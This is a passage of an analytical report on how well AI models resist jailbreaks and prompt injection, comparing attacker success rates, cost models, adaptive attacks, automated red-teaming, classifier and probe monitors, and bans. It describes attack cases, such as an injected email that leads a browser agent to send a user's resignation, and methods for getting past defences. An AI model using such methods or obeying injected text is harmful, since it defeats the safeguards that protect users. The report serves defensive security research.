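| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
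| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable attacker, had the highest success rate against every target. Its rate was more than double the next best attacker's against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and it was the only one of the four attackers to break Argon. With up to 320 tries, its success rate against Argon rose to 34%.

The three Flash models had much closer success rates as attackers. With 100 scenarios, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. Although a large improvement in a model can help an attacker a great deal, small ones may therefore do little.

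The last three rows are for open-weight models, which all four attackers broke more than 90% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues point out that these models perform well on standard capability benchmarks. Capability didn't protect them, so the large differences between targets must depend a lot on how developers trained each model.

Hacking ability may matter more than persuasion for this kind of attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that five attackers' ranking on prompt injection largely matched their ranking on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Argon scored 87% on ExploitBench, while the second-best attacker scored 54%. However, five models are too few to separate hacking ability from general capability.

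These tests gave the attackers two advantages. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, which an outsider would face. They also used Gemini attackers without the usual safety classifiers, and an outsider would have trouble getting such models.

### Why search suits the attacker

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a success is

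c / p

A better attacking model raises p, but it may also raise c, because larger models cost more to run. Switching models saves money if p grows by a larger factor than c. Against the example target that scores 0.85, the attacker scoring 0.62 needs about 20 attempts and the one scoring 0.80 needs about 5, so the better attacker is worth using if each of its attempts costs less than four times as much.

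How much extra an attacker should pay for a more capable model depends on how strong the target is. Under Panfilov and colleagues' formula, widening the gap by one unit multiplies p by almost e^1.73, or 5.6, when success is rare. When the attacker already succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect attacker would raise p by only a quarter, to 100%. Attackers therefore have little reason to use an expensive model against a weak target, and a more capable model saves them the most against the best-defended systems, where success is rarest.

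An attacker can also tolerate many failures, because one success is often enough. If that success is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can use it for many requests and share it with others, so one search serves many uses, at least until the developer discovers the jailbreak and fixes it.

The cost c covers more than running a model. The attacker also has to check whether each answer is useful, which is easy for a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but much harder for biology instructions the attacker doesn't understand. A closed-model developer can raise c further by banning accounts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at anywhere from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model.

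The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request, which can be badly wrong. For example, an attack might have a 20% chance of working per try on half of all requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average is about 10%, which suggests 10 tries per success. But the easy requests take 5 tries on average and the hard ones take 1,000. Someone who wants to embarrass a company with any harmful answer will find the model easy to break, while someone who needs one particular answer may give up.

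When requests differ this much, extra tries bring slower progress than the simple formula predicts. According to the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks roughly as a power of k when there is no added attack. If that power is −0.5, for example, the attacker needs a hundred times as many tries to make total failure ten times less likely. A strong attack adds an exponential term, so total failure soon becomes very unlikely as k grows. A better attack can therefore raise p on a typical try and also make the chance of at least one success rise faster as the number of tries grows.

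### Finding the weakest point

A capable attacker can vary its attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model this as a game in which the attacker can disguise a harmful request in n different ways. The defender has limited effort, B, to spread over the n disguises, and each unit of effort can block one disguise completely. The attacker sees how the defender has spread the effort and picks the least protected disguise.

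If work against one disguise gives no protection against any other, the defender can do no better than spread its effort evenly. For an attacker with a single goal, the chance of success is then

1 − B / n

The attacker can increase n quickly by combining disguises. Twenty disguises give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so a defender with B = 10 would soon be overwhelmed.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that protection doesn't carry over. The full model allows for carry-over, and a small amount changes the result completely. Suppose that effort against one disguise is 5% as effective against each of the others:

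| Disguises combined | Possible choices, n | Attacker's success with no carry-over | Attacker's success with 5% carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 190 | 95% | 45% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99% | 49% |

With 5% carry-over, the attacker's success never rises above 50%, however many combinations there are. With 10%, the defender blocks everything. In reality, carry-over would vary between disguises, and an attacker would look for the ones that earlier training protects against least.

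More capable targets could help developers here if they generalised better from the attacks they were trained on. Howe and colleagues found some evidence of this when they moved the attack text slightly, but not when they moved it to the beginning of the input. The model also doesn't account for the drawbacks of complicated disguises for the attacker. Wu and colleagues note that answers can become less useful as an attacker adds disguises, because the target has to fit the harmful content into an increasingly odd request.

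One proposal is that defenders could remove the attacker's advantage by misleading it. A system might appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless, useless answer, so that the attacker concentrates on a weakness that doesn't exist. Under the proposal's assumptions, the number of possible combinations then no longer matters. But this would work only on attackers that can't tell a useful answer from a useless one, and a more capable attacking model should be better at checking.

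### Adapting to a fixed defence

Developers usually have to release a defence before they know who will attack it, and the attacker can then study how it behaves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

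Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate its vulnerability. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but 96% against an attack that adapted to it. For two defences that add or repeat instructions, the rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. A separate detector called PIGuard did better, but the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

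Knowing how the defence worked helped the attackers, but they often succeeded without that knowledge. MELON detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different task and comparing the results. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time without using any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether anyone could break these defences at all. For some defences, the attacker also saw information that a real service might hide, such as a detector's confidence. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time under those conditions could still need a lot of computing power. The defences based on training had also mostly learned from a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training, which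 generates new attacks as the model trains, has given meaningful robustness in computer vision, though only against the kinds of attack used in training.

A defence that looks promising may fail once someone attacks it in earnest. Hagendorff and colleagues, for instance, nearly stopped DeepSeek-R1 from jailbreaking other models by adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. Only 5 of 900 attacking messages then produced the worst grade of answer. But DeepSeek-R1 was using the same instructions as before and had no chance to prepare for the reminder. Nasr and colleagues had beaten similar defences by letting the attacker adjust.

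More capable models also seem to be better at this adjustment. Kurakin and colleagues normally gave their attackers a library of strategies that had worked before. Without the library, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash against a copy of itself fell from 27% to 9%. Argon's success rate against the same target hardly changed, from 66% to 65%, so it could apparently find effective strategies without the library.

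When Argon started with an empty library but could add its own successes, it reached a 95% success rate, compared with 39% for the weaker attacker. Each scenario a strong attacker solves can therefore make the next one easier, so a success rate from isolated attempts will understate what such an attacker can do over time. Calculating c / p leaves out this effect because it treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones.

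AI systems can also improve the attack method itself. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) reports that AI agents discovered new attack algorithms. The best of these succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

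In the compute comparison from the previous section, A = k · D^s, a better attack method lowers k, so the developer would have to use more compute to restore the old level of protection. But the algorithms in *Claudini* were developed for attackers who have the target's weights, so they threaten open-weight models more directly than closed ones.

### Does an attacker who stays the same lose ground?

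The capability gap can also favour the developer. If targets keep improving and an attacker doesn't, δ and the attacker's success rate both fall. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this could eventually make human red-teamers ineffective. They put human capability at a benchmark score of 0.898. On the typical curve, a person would succeed about 49% of the time against a target that scores 0.85, 11% against one at 0.95 and 2% against one at 0.98.

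The direction of this forecast is more credible than its figures. People differ a great deal in how well they can jailbreak a model, and someone with no academic knowledge may be very good at it. The curve also comes from models attacking models, so applying it to people assumes that a human and a model with the same test score are equally good attackers.

Results from Google DeepMind give some support for this. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, the success rate was 83% against itself, 21% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, 24% against 3.8 Flash and zero against Argon. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks from a public competition between human red-teamers now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these were old attacks reused on new models. The low rate shows that developers have learned to resist what people tried before, but it is weaker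 evidence of how well the models would resist new attacks by the same people.

People who could adapt their attacks still outperformed automated search in 2025. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who as a group broke every one of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while automated search broke 69%. This suggests that human attackers were still some way from becoming ineffective. It doesn't contradict a forecast about individuals, because 500 people trying different ideas are a much stronger attacker than one person.

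Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specifically to find attacks, which OpenAI uses to test its own systems. On a set of scenarios from the human competition, the model's attacks succeeded substantially more often than human-written ones. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the model is better than human red-teamers in general. The model could also generate new attacks for the test, while the human attacks were already written.

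A newer model isn't always harder to attack, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran the same two families of automated attack on three Claude models. The success rate per attempt was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8, and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. All three rates are low, and two families of attack can't represent everything an attacker might try. Still, the attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which shouldn't happen if every release is both more capable and more robust.

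In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a red-teamer from the UK AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a team needs to break a model. By that measure, some safeguards have improved considerably, although all are still vulnerable. This is roughly what we would expect from the capability gap when skilled people attack more capable models, but the safeguards around the models have also improved, so the extra time can't be credited to capability alone.

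The forecast also applies only to people who work without help. Attackers who hand part of the search to a model become more capable whenever they switch to a better one. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Argon as the attacker raised the success rate from 21% to 69%. Whether outsiders can make that switch depends on whether the better model complies with requests to attack and whether its developer notices what they are doing.

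## What can a closed-model developer do that an attacker cannot?

A closed-model developer can train on attacks that outsiders never see, test a new model before anyone else has it, screen every conversation with a second model, and cut off users who keep trying to break the rules. These advantages come mainly from owning the service, so most would remain even if attackers had an equally capable model. Extra reasoning before an answer depends more on capability, because it helps only a model that reasons well. Capability also improves the tools used in the other defences, but Anthropic's published results suggest that developers may use much of that improvement to reduce costs and false refusals instead of making their systems harder to break.

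### Finding attacks before outsiders do

The developer chooses the training data, and attackers can't see what it chose. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains Atlas's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. This model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the draft and test it again. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that work and also uses them to improve its monitoring.

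In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the model also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

An outsider could train a similar attacking model, and it would improve with each new base model, as OpenAI's does. But outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so they learn less from each failure. The developer also gets the new model first and can run it without refusals or monitoring, as Kurakin and colleagues did when they used Gemini attackers without the usual safety classifiers. Early access ends when the model is released, but only the developer can see the full reasoning for as long as it keeps that reasoning hidden.

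Developers can also outspend most attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 chips running for a year, or $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model from the previous section, trains alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side faces stronger opponents as the other improves. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sol had one-sixth as many failures on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, its predecessor from four months earlier. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI has used earlier automated red-teamers since GPT-5.3, and checked that its models had not become more robust just by refusing more tasks.

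A sixfold fall in the success rate means an attacker needs about six times as many tries. The capability-gap formula in the previous section implies that an attacker could offset this by replacing a model that scores 0.80 on MMLU-Pro with one that scores about 0.92. However, the formula describes jailbreaks and is only a rough guide to prompt injection. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also differ in both capability and training, so the comparison can't show which produced the improvement.

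Automated search can miss whole types of attack. In earlier research, OpenAI noted that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. More capable models helped by suggesting goals for the attacks, judging whether they succeeded and recognising which were really different.

Even if a developer finds successful attacks, training on them may not protect the model in general. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that protection from this kind of training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. A developer also gives up some control over training if it lets customers fine-tune its closed model.

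### A second model to screen conversations

Because of these limits, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained separate models, called classifiers, to screen the main model's inputs and outputs. They began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A model that does not refuse requests then generated example requests and answers for each category, as well as new attacks based on descriptions of known ones. The team varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles.

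One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold. It has to stop a harmful answer early, because the user has already seen everything written before the stop.

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a real product.

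One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an engineering mistake that let users see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A monitor can therefore fail even when it classifies the conversation correctly.

Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the red-teamers' attempts against different combinations of defences. The attacks worked about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% on one trained to refuse, 2% when the team added the request classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. This suggests that the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction, but the test probably understates what refusal training can do, because the red-teamers had often reworded their requests to sound harmless.

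Blocking only some answers can still help if an attacker needs many of them. The best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer for each step of a dangerous process. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because a jailbreak that works for one step may work for similar ones, and the attacker may find missing details elsewhere.

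Anthropic then built a more practical version using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is small enough to be due to chance.

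### Security, cost or fewer false refusals

A developer with a better monitor has to choose how to use the improvement. Suppose a monitor scores every conversation for harm, and the scores of harmless and harmful conversations form two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart. The developer blocks every conversation that scores above a threshold. If a better monitor moves the centres to five standard deviations apart, the developer can change the threshold in different ways:

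| Monitor and threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| Better monitor, for more security | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| Better monitor, for fewer false refusals | 1 in 46,000 | 18% |

In the last row, the system is exactly as easy to break as before. The developer could also keep both original error rates and switch to a smaller monitor that costs less to run.

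Anthropic's next system shows that the savings in compute can be large. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together, because some attacks had made each look harmless on its own. This used 50% more compute than the previous system, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to check everything first and send only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check. The probe is a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

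If the first check costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and a share e of conversations goes on to the second check, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

If c₂ is 1, the small classifier used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of conversations, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no extra compute, because the main model has already computed the activations, and it passed on about 5.5% of conversations. This lowers the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the compute used with the small classifier, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

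| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Moving from the exchange classifier to a two-stage system cut the cost by more than 80% but hardly changed the rate of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get fairly detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Anthropic therefore took nearly all of the improvement as savings rather than added robustness. The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

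The evidence for greater security is much weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the previous system in 695,000 queries, and one in the final system in 198,000. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed.

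Most of the drop in refusals seems to have happened before the redesign. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original classifiers, a fall of 87%, but the previous system in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. No participant in the two-stage system's bounty programme found one either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system may therefore reflect who tested it as much as how secure it is.

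### When the model understands more than its monitor

A capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses, so as models become more capable, more of these requests can get through unless the monitor improves too. Developers can widen this gap by using smaller monitors to save money. In Anthropic's 2025 prototype, the classifiers and the guarded model were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its later systems use smaller Haiku models to guard Sonnet and Opus.

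Sharma and colleagues trained monitoring classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. The larger request classifiers also lost less accuracy on attacks that differed from their training data. This is evidence that capability can make robustness training more useful to a developer, although the benefit is in the monitor rather than the model that answers users. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the same models before training, so we can't tell whether the larger ones gained more from it or were already better.

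A disguised request can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. If more capable models handle disguises better, attackers will lose less of the model's ability by disguising requests, but this experiment covered only one model.

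The probe may reduce the mismatch because it reads the activations of the model it guards. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its activations may reveal that meaning. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, a probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they made different mistakes. The red-teamers had no chance to adapt their attacks to the probe, so the later test of the full system is better evidence of how well it works.

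A probe also benefits from the main model's capability, because it can use what the model understands. The developer has to run the model to read its activations and act on the result, and an attacker who uses the service can't switch the probe off.

### More time to reason

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't require a list of attacks, because the model can compare each new request with its rules. It may therefore help against attacks that nobody has anticipated.

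In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning affects the success of attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In some tests, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked block of text that pushed it towards a wrong answer. The researchers varied both the attacker's effort and the compute the model spent on reasoning. Attacks succeeded more often with more effort, but at any fixed level of effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model spent more compute on reasoning. Attacks that hid instructions in web pages followed a similar pattern. The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks.

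The benefit against human attackers was smaller. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the testers retried successful attacks at the other levels, the attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

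For extra reasoning to help, the model also needs a clear rule to apply. A maths problem has one right answer, but it can be unclear whether giving general information about a crime counts as helping someone commit it. With such requests, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think this was because the attacker often found a wording that the policy didn't clearly forbid.

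Attackers can interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the model think less, which worked much better against o1-mini than against the more capable o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can be a problem too. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

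A little more reasoning can even help the attacker at first. With almost no reasoning, the model sometimes failed to understand the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded more often with some reasoning, then less often with more. Greater capability could have a similar effect if a model became able to follow the attacker's instructions before it was good enough at recognising them as an attack.

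Reasoning gave much less protection against manipulated images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* points out that attacks on a version of o1 with vision still worked 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46% originally. This fits the paper's finding that extra computation helps mainly when training has already prepared a model for such attacks.

One experiment measured how unlikely a model was to produce what the attacker wanted after 100 steps of an attack, with and without an instruction to ignore text inside an image. The instruction made the attack easier on a model without adversarial training, lowering the measure from 6.4 to 2.9. It made the attack harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, raising the measure from 13.5 to 21.2.

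A closed-model developer can hide the model's reasoning from attackers, and part of the benefit of longer reasoning depends on this. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because attackers can sometimes extract it or influence it through the tools a model uses.

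### Teaching the model its rules

A model must learn its rules before it can reason about them. Many training methods give a model examples of good and bad answers and leave it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. It gives the model requests along with the relevant safety rules, and records the model's reasoning and answers, so nobody has to write examples by hand. It then removes the rules from these examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. Finally, a second model, which is given the rules, scores new answers in place of human labelers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

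OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. These goals usually conflict, so improving on both suggests that o1 was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, o1 differed from the other models in capability and reasoning as well as safety training, so the comparison can't show whether a more capable model gained more from the same training.

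Any developer can copy the method but may get weaker results. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning models of several sizes to teach six small open models. The small models learned to reason about safety, but they kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour and were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

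A stronger teacher didn't always produce a safer student, but weaker teachers did more damage to the student's general ability. The largest student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher. A developer that has its own strong reasoning model can use it as the teacher and avoid that loss, so this advantage comes from capability. But the students had at most 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study how much a leading model would gain.

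### Logs, bans and patches

Once a closed model is in use, the developer can connect many failed attempts to the same user. Bans add to the attacker's expected cost per success, which was c / p in the previous section. If a new account costs a and the developer bans each account after m failed tries, the cost becomes about

(c + a/m) / p

For example, if an attempt costs 5 cents and works 0.1% of the time, each success costs the attacker about $50 without bans. If accounts cost $10 and the developer bans each one after five failures, a success costs about $2,050. Bans don't require a more capable model, but they make robustness more valuable, because halving the success rate adds $50 to the attacker's cost per success without bans and $2,050 with them.

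Bans are less effective if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model will leave few failed attempts in the closed-model developer's logs, provided the jailbreak also works on the closed model. Bans are also less effective if attackers can buy accounts cheaply or steal them. A cautious developer has to allow a fairly high number of failed attempts before banning an account, because some people have innocent reasons for asking about dangerous subjects.

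In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public test without these measures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal use, it says, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the system when it found a weakness.

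The test was also easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon might have to follow the instructions to find out. But a determined group could spend far more than a week on the search, and wouldn't report its jailbreak to claim a prize.

The developer can also limit who can access dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. This keeps those abilities from some attackers even if they jailbreak the public version, as long as the developer vets trusted users well and those users protect their accounts.

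When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests the model again. It can also train the model to resist imitations of attacks it sees in use. Anthropic can add a new category to its constitution and generate new training data for its classifiers. These repairs depend on the developer controlling the service, though a more capable model can help by producing more varied examples of the attack.

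A patch may block one version of a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted publicly known methods for their tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* instead of copying the exact prompts, which they expected companies to have patched. A patch may also come too late if an attacker keeps the jailbreak secret, since the developer may not learn of it until after the attacker has the answers.

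## Do deployed closed models show that developers are ahead?

The developers of the best-defended closed models are ahead of attackers who reuse published jailbreaks, but outside tests don't show that these developers are ahead of skilled attackers who keep adapting. Their lead covers only some dangerous subjects at some companies. It seems to come mostly from those companies' work on safeguards, though greater model capability may make that work more productive.

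### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because the experts could find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

These times measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak; reusing one takes much less effort. Seven hours is only a day's work for one expert, though the Institute expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison also covers only two systems, which the Institute does not name, so it shows what one developer achieved, not how the whole industry is doing.

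By December 2025 the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, attackers could get forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute lists ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 among the systems his team had worked on, so the systems it jailbroke include products from a company that invests heavily in safeguards.

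Progress was uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The Institute also found that a model could be hard to jailbreak for biological misuse but much easier for other harmful requests. Some systems answered a few malicious requests without any jailbreak.

### How much capability explains

In the Institute's comparison of released models, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). The Institute measured capability by scores on GPQA, the science test, and robustness by the average success rate of attacks from a public red-teaming competition. If capability alone made models robust, the most capable products should be the hardest to attack, and the relationship should be stronger than this.

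The weak relationship between capability and robustness is fairly good evidence that capability alone does little to make a model robust. Companies with very capable models probably also have more money for safeguards, which should make robustness rise with capability even if capability has no effect of its own.

But R² doesn't measure whether the same training works better on a more capable model. The table shows how many hours an expert needs to break each model in two imaginary markets of four models each.

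| | Less capable, untrained | Less capable, trained | More capable, untrained | More capable, trained | R² for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Market B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.14 |

In market A, training adds 3 hours to the less capable model and 7 to the more capable one, so the more capable model gains 4 hours more. In market B, training adds 5 hours to both, so there is no difference. R² for capability is almost the same in the two markets because training causes most of the variation in each, and this R² counts all of that variation as unexplained. A low R² is therefore compatible with a large interaction between capability and training, with none, or with a negative one.

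### The same 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a better comparison between companies, because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

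In July 2026, Timm and colleagues reported results for xAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests from a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

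| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did best in the same domains as random search, so experience seems to have mainly helped it exploit known weak points more efficiently. It produced no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

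Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, including the two weaker ones, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend between $102 and $206 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These estimates are higher than the $58 and $278 in the table because the table divides the money spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found, while the estimates for each domain are the cost to an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, pays to confirm that it is reliable and then stops. The choice of method makes a large difference. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, while the second method gives $206. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking is more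 reliable than the prices, since Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

The automatic judge was strict, which could have hidden some jailbreaks. People who labelled 600 responses by hand found that the judge had missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because an earlier model, Grok 4.3, had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology under the same rules. Still, the judge's strictness may account for part of the apparent strength in biology.

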